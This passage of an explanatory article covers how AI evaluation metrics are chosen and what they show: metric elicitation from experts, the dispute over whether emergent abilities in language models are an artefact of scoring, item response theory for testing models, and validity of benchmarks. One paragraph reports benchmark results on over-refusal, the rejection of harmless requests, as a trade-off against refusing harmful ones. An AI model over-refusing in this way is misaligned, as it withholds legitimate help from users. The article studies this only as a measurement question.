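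Robertson and colleagues also proved that an inconsistent expert can be treated as someone who draws a new cut-off at random for each patient, provided the expert flags patients more often as their probability of illness rises. The aim is then to recover the distribution of cut-offs, or its median. This handles random variation well but does not solve the framing problem, because a different description of the task could shift the whole distribution.

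Asking for diagnoses can also confuse a doctor's values with their estimates of risk. A doctor may flag a patient because the doctor thinks missing an illness is terrible or because the patient looks sicker than the model estimates, and the program attributes the decision to the doctor's values in both cases. Comparing confusion matrices avoids this problem because the outcomes are given, so the doctor doesn't have to estimate each patient's risk.

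This approach brings metric elicitation closer to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour. In the quadratic paper, Hiranandani and colleagues distinguish the two, arguing that inverse reinforcement learning mostly learns linear rewards from demonstrations and that its nonlinear methods have no guarantees on the number of queries. In metric elicitation, the algorithm chooses the questions, and researchers use the shape of the feasible set to prove how many it needs. Robertson and colleagues, however, describe their framework as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person helps a machine learn the person's goals.

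Laidlaw and Russell's *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) had already studied one-off decisions of this kind. They object that inverse reinforcement learning usually makes strong assumptions about what the observer knows of the person's environment, although people make many important decisions under uncertainty. Their method observes decisions passively, so its error shrinks at best in inverse proportion to the number of decisions. Robertson and colleagues' method learns faster because it chooses which patients to ask about.

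### What the confusion matrix leaves out

Two classifiers with the same confusion matrix can differ in price and speed. In *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation*, Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues (2025) extended the method for correct predictions to include such factors. In tests on synthetic data, their search quickly converged on the true metric. Fairness is harder to include fully. The 2020 fairness paper acknowledges that rates for whole groups can miss unfairness to individuals, and that the method has trouble with groups that overlap or change.

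*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) has stakeholders compare policies for allocating donor hearts, rather than confusion matrices. Each policy is described by six measures, including the years of life gained per transplant, the transplant rate for disadvantaged patients and the distance each heart travels. In one of the paper's methods, a language model reads a person's earlier choices and the reasons given for most of them, then infers how much weight the person gives each measure and predicts the next choice. The reasons can reveal a consideration that the six measures omit.

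*Explaining Human Preferences via Metrics for Structured 3D Reconstruction* (2025) collects people's choices between pairs of computer-made 3D models and checks which existing metrics agree with them. Some versions of F1 agreed well. But people tended to rate all reconstructions below a certain quality as equally bad, and often slightly preferred no reconstruction to a completely wrong one. If people judge classifiers the same way, this is a problem for the multiclass methods, because many of their queries compare classifiers close to random guessing.

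### Whose trade-off counts

The ten subjects in the cancer trial had cut-offs ranging from 0.03 to 0.36, with a median of 0.13. A hospital that adopted the median would clear a patient with a 10% risk, even though two subjects would have flagged that patient. It would also flag a patient with a 20% risk, whom two other subjects would have cleared.

Robertson and colleagues favour the median cut-off for groups of experts. If everyone prefers cut-offs closer to their own, a majority will prefer the median to any alternative. However, the median ignores how strongly the minority feels, and patients have no say unless they are on the panel. The argument also requires preferences that fall along a single line. Preferences over six error weights don't, so majorities may prefer metric A to B, B to C and C to A.

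Choosing who should be on the panel is a separate problem. Hiranandani suggests groups of ethicists or other decision-makers for fairness metrics. For internet services, the quadratic paper suggests running two classifiers on different groups of users and treating the one with more engagement as preferred, although people may engage most with a system they would not choose on reflection. The same paper lists as a limitation that it has no concrete answer about who the oracles should be, and warns that mistakes in eliciting fairness metrics could make things worse for protected groups.

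The 2025 textbook by Truong, Haupt and Koyejo covers metric elicitation in its chapter on which questions to ask. According to the Stanford slides on this topic, well-chosen comparisons can save 80% of annotation costs. The book then treats disagreement as a problem of social choice, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. It links direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers, to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives candidates points based on their place in each voter's ranking. In a further chapter, on whose preferences matter, Truong, Haupt and Koyejo argue that technical choices at every stage of learning from preferences embed value judgments. Using the median of the ten subjects' cut-offs is one such choice. The mean is 0.15, so a patient with a 14% risk would be flagged under the median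 and cleared under the mean.

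## From choosing a metric to judging what a model can do

The choice of metric also affects what researchers conclude about progress. By 2022, several teams had reported that large language models gain some abilities abruptly. Small and somewhat larger models failed at a task such as four-digit addition, and then a much larger one succeeded. Researchers called these emergent abilities. Nobody can predict them by extrapolating from smaller models, so a dangerous ability might also arrive without warning. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many of these jumps come from the metric, while the models improve gradually.

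### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Language models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or a few digits. Suppose the correct answer to a question has five tokens. The exact-match metric gives 1 point if all five are right and 0 otherwise. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect answer is p⁵, and the expected number of wrong tokens is 5(1 − p).

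| Accuracy per token | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.002 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Exact match stays close to zero until the model gets half of the tokens right, then climbs quickly. The number of wrong tokens falls in proportion to the gain in per-token accuracy. A small test exaggerates this contrast. On 100 questions, the model in the first row has a 78% chance of scoring exactly zero on exact match.

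Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false and use it as an approximation. The assumption affects exact match but not the expected number of wrong tokens. If the five tokens were always right or wrong together, exact match would equal the accuracy per token and the jump would disappear.

To bring in model size, they assume that a model's loss per token, −log p, follows a power law in its number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers in the model). For an answer of L tokens, this gives

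exact match = exp(−L(N/c)^α),

where c is a positive constant and α is negative. Suppose that quadrupling a model halves the loss, and that a model with 6.7 billion parameters gets half of its tokens right. The GPT-3 models then available had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. Their accuracy per token would be 0.05, 0.21, 0.50 and 0.87, and their exact match on five tokens would be 0.00, 0.00, 0.03 and 0.51.

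On a logarithmic axis, the exact-match curve for five tokens has the same shape as the curve for one token, but is shifted to models 25 times as large. In this example, longer answers therefore make the rise happen at larger models but don't make it steeper. The rise looks like a jump because the smaller models all score near zero and the two largest differ in size by a factor of 26, with no model in between.

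### Scoring the same answers differently

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. By exact match, performance jumped with model size when the answer had four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, the improvement was gradual. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, consistent with p⁵.

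They next examined published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Jason Wei, a researcher who had helped define the term "emergent abilities," had annotated a list of them by hand, and the abilities on it appeared under only 4 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics. Two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for over 92% of the cases. Multiple-choice grade gives a point if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. With two options, raising the correct option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the grade from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which is based on squared errors in the probabilities, changes only from 0.26 to 0.24. When the researchers switched to the Brier score for Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared.

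The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results use those two metrics, since common metrics will account for more of any finding. Schaeffer and colleagues also screened the results with an emergence score, which divides the total change in performance by the typical change between neighbouring models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to their threshold of 100. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have an emergence score of only 8.5, despite the obvious jump. The hand-annotated list does not depend on this threshold.

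Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported emergent abilities. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and reconstruct it, and found that the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the images with an error below a fixed cut-off, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they scored a point only for getting a whole sequence of characters right.

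This last test shows most clearly that a metric can cause a jump, because the researchers changed the metric but not the networks. It cannot show that every published jump has the same cause, and Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that language models may have real emergent abilities. In *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, Schaeffer made a broader forecast than the experiments support, saying of artificial general intelligence that "we should be able to see it coming."

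### Thresholds under continuous metrics

Du, Zeng and colleagues tested the explanation in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, and evaluated them on 12 English and Chinese datasets. They compared the models by pre-training loss, the average error in predicting the next token of the training text. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size.

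On eight datasets, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of math word problems), the models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for the exam questions with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and still found the threshold.

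The Brier score improved before the threshold, but a model's score can improve without the model learning any answers. With four options, a model that always puts all its probability on one option at random has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives every option a probability of 25% gets a better score, 0.75, even though it has learned no more about the answers. Only scores below 0.75 beat uninformed guessing. Some of the smooth improvement in the Brier score in the LaMDA result may also have come from more cautious guesses.

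The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues had questioned sudden leaps, whereas Du and colleagues found a late start followed by a gradual climb. Du and colleagues also redefine an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have, which does not require a leap. But a late start also makes forecasting difficult, because someone who saw only models with a loss above 2.2 would have predicted that performance would stay at chance. The 2.2 threshold also can't be applied to every model, because losses are not comparable between models trained on different text or with different tokens.

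*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same time. This is evidence that models can reorganise suddenly, but it comes from small models and doesn't cover the tasks on which researchers had claimed emergence. As late as October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

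Another objection, raised by computer scientist Tianshi Li in Quanta Magazine (2024), is that Schaeffer and colleagues do not explain how to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when. Their formula predicts exact match from the accuracy per token and the length of the answer. But one must first forecast the accuracy per token for that task, and Du and colleagues' results show that it can stay at chance for a long time.

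### When only a perfect answer is useful

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepts that some jumps become smooth under another metric but denies that this makes them unimportant. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei argues that giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and would not help test whether the model can add.

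In AIhub's *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), Miranda replies that schools do give partial credit and don't conclude that a pupil who forgets to carry a one can't do arithmetic. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous metrics for forecasting, and larger tests for anyone who prefers an abrupt metric. These replies are compatible with Wei's point, because a developer can use accuracy per token to predict when a model will become useful and exact match to decide whether it is useful now.

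Metric elicitation supports Wei here, because it bases the choice of metric on the user's values, not on the smoothness of a graph. Suppose system A always gets one of five digits wrong, while system B gets all five right half of the time and all five wrong otherwise. B has the higher exact-match score (0.5 against 0), but A gets fewer digits wrong on average (1 against 2.5). A teacher who gives partial credit would choose A, and an accountant who needs the exact total would choose B. Their choices would show how much each values a partly correct answer. Existing elicitation methods would need to be extended to cover this case, since they compare confusion matrices, which do not record how errors cluster within an answer.

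Schaeffer and colleagues come close to this question in their limitations section, writing that the best metric "arguably depends on human preferences". They add that they know of no studies on whether human judgement itself has abrupt thresholds. The later study of 3D reconstructions, in which people rated everything below a certain quality as equally bad, suggests that it sometimes has them.

### Influence or resemblance

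Both lines of work treat a score as a chosen function of a model's results. Elicitation seeks the function that matches a person's values, and the 2023 paper examines how the choice of function changes the shape of a trend. There is little evidence that the second line of work grew out of the first.

None of the 39 references in the 2023 paper is about metric elicitation. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Schaeffer conceived the research and Koyejo supervised it. Stanford HAI reported that Schaeffer's doubts began at a lecture on emergent abilities. Miranda told AIhub about discussions in a class and also credited Schaeffer with the idea. Neither account mentions elicitation.

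Stanford Trustworthy AI Research says that its earlier work on metric elicitation continues to "inform current research directions". That statement also covers three other subjects, including robust distributed learning, and doesn't link any of them to a particular later paper. TWIML AI's *Are Emergent Behaviors in LLMs an Illusion?* (2024) lists Koyejo's older interview on elicitation as a resource for an episode about the 2023 paper, but this isn't evidence that the elicitation work influenced the paper. The abstract of Koyejo's talk on AI measurement, Stanford HAI's *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), names other methods but not elicitation.

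Koyejo may have brought a long-standing interest in metrics to supervising the project, but the documents show only that he worked on both.

### Separating ability from difficulty

The 2023 paper holds a model's answers fixed and changes how they are scored. In later work, Koyejo and his collaborators also examine which questions a test includes and what its score means. The choice of questions matters because a model that gets 70% on an easy test may be weaker than one that gets 60% on a hard test. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025, with Koyejo as last author) addresses this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together.

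They use its simplest version, the Rasch model, in which

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(z − θ)),

where θ is the model's ability and z is the question's difficulty. A model with ability 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 12% chance at difficulty 3. The researchers first estimate the difficulties from the answers of many models. They can then estimate a new model's ability from a few questions, even if other models answered different ones.

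Truong and colleagues applied this to 172 language models and 217,268 questions from 22 datasets. They estimated a model's ability from 50 questions and predicted its answers to 50 others. They measured the predictions by AUC, the chance that a correctly answered question gets a higher predicted probability than a wrongly answered one. The Rasch model reached 0.78, against 0.50 for the average score. The average score is a weak baseline here because it gives every question the same prediction for any single model, so it cannot do better than 0.50. A fairer test used easy and hard sets of 100 questions each. The average score often differed widely from the model's score on the full dataset, while the Rasch estimates stayed consistent with it.

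Estimating difficulty normally requires answers from many models to every question. The "amortized" part of the method avoids this by training a second model to predict difficulty from the question's text, which worked about as well as the usual procedure. The tester can then choose each question based on the current estimate of the tested model's ability. The most informative question is one the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, much as Robertson and colleagues' program chose patients at the median of the possible cut-offs. But Truong and colleagues do not cite Hiranandani, and adaptive testing has its own history in education.

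Choosing questions this way reduced the number needed for a reliable estimate by 53% on average and up to 86%. As in most of the elicitation papers, the researchers tested this on simulated subjects, so the reduction may be smaller for real models that do not fit the Rasch formula. The method also needs answers marked right or wrong, often by exact match. It corrects for question difficulty but not for any distortion from the scoring rule.

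### What a score is evidence for

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from a test score, so even a reliable score can be valid evidence for a narrow claim but poor evidence for a broad one. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI. Koyejo is one of the paper's two joint senior authors, and Salaudeen earned a doctorate in Koyejo's group.

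They first ask whether a claim concerns something directly measurable, such as accuracy on textbook algebra, or an abstract quality, such as mathematical reasoning. They then consider five kinds of validity:

- **Content:** whether the questions cover the subject.
- **Criterion:** whether the score predicts another outcome or agrees with a trusted measure.
- **Construct:** whether the test captures the abstract quality in question.
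- **External:** whether the result holds in other settings.
- **Consequential:** what happens when people act on the score.

Their main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score is reasonable evidence that a model can answer such questions, because experts wrote them and do much better on them than non-experts. The evidence for even this claim has gaps, since the questions may miss some topics and nobody had compared the results with other science tests. A claim about general reasoning needs much more evidence, including that the score agrees with other tests of reasoning and does not merely reflect memory. Salaudeen and colleagues rate the evidence for each claim, but they call the ratings subjective and do not test whether other evaluators would agree.

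Salaudeen and colleagues come close to the concerns of metric elicitation in one footnote. They warn that even a perfectly measured property can lead to an invalid claim if the cut-off does not fit the consequences of errors, as in the example of the 1,000 patients. They cite the educational literature on setting pass marks.

*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025), which Koyejo co-wrote, proposes revising metrics based on how systems are used. For instance, if monitoring shows that users misunderstand working code, developers should start testing its readability too. This approach identifies what matters by observing failures instead of asking people to compare options. Koyejo, whom Meta hired in June 2026, told TIME (*Sanmi Koyejo*, 2026) that a hospital or regulator should be able to find out, with an error bar, "whether a given evaluation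 means anything in their setting".

### What 56 benchmarks measure

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested part of the validity framework empirically. Koyejo is one of eleven authors, and the first author, Desai, is at the University of Michigan, so the paper is a collaboration that extends beyond Koyejo's group. AIMS, a Stanford community for AI measurement, lists this paper and the two 2025 papers by Truong and Salaudeen among its research. This links Koyejo to AIMS through shared work but does not show that Koyejo leads it.

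The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and 39 for safety concepts such as bias. They excluded eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or depended too much on answer formatting. For the rest, they checked whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models similarly and those for different concepts ranked them differently.

Safety benchmarks often failed the first check. Those for bias or for refusing harmful requests frequently disagreed with others that had the same label. Capability benchmarks failed the second, since tests of knowledge agreed with tests of reasoning about as well as tests of reasoning agreed with each other. Over-refusal benchmarks, which test whether models reject harmless requests, were an exception. Models that did well on refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on them, as their designers had expected.

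Benchmarks also tended to agree more closely when they shared a scoring format. In a statistical model of agreement between pairs of benchmarks, sharing a format had a coefficient of 0.275 and sharing a concept had one of 0.138. When the researchers reduced format to two categories, graded by a language model or not, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and sharing a concept no longer predicted closer agreement. This fits the 2023 argument that scoring rules shape conclusions, but the evidence is weaker because benchmarks with different formats also differ in their questions, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues re-scored identical answers.

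The findings held for models released before and after October 2024. However, Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability, which could make many capability tests agree even if they measure different skills. Weak agreement between safety tests doesn't prove the tests are bad, because "bias" may cover several distinct problems.

BBQ is a bias test with questions such as which of two people is strong, given only that both go to the gym. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may miss it through prejudice or poor reasoning. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. DecodingTrust-Fair, from a set of tests that Koyejo helped to create in 2023, had a similar problem. Models predict people's incomes, and the test compares the predictions across race and sex. A model that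 knows more about actual income inequality may therefore look more biased. Models that ranked higher on knowledge tended to rank lower on DecodingTrust-Fair, and this relationship was stronger than the test's relationship with other measures of bias.
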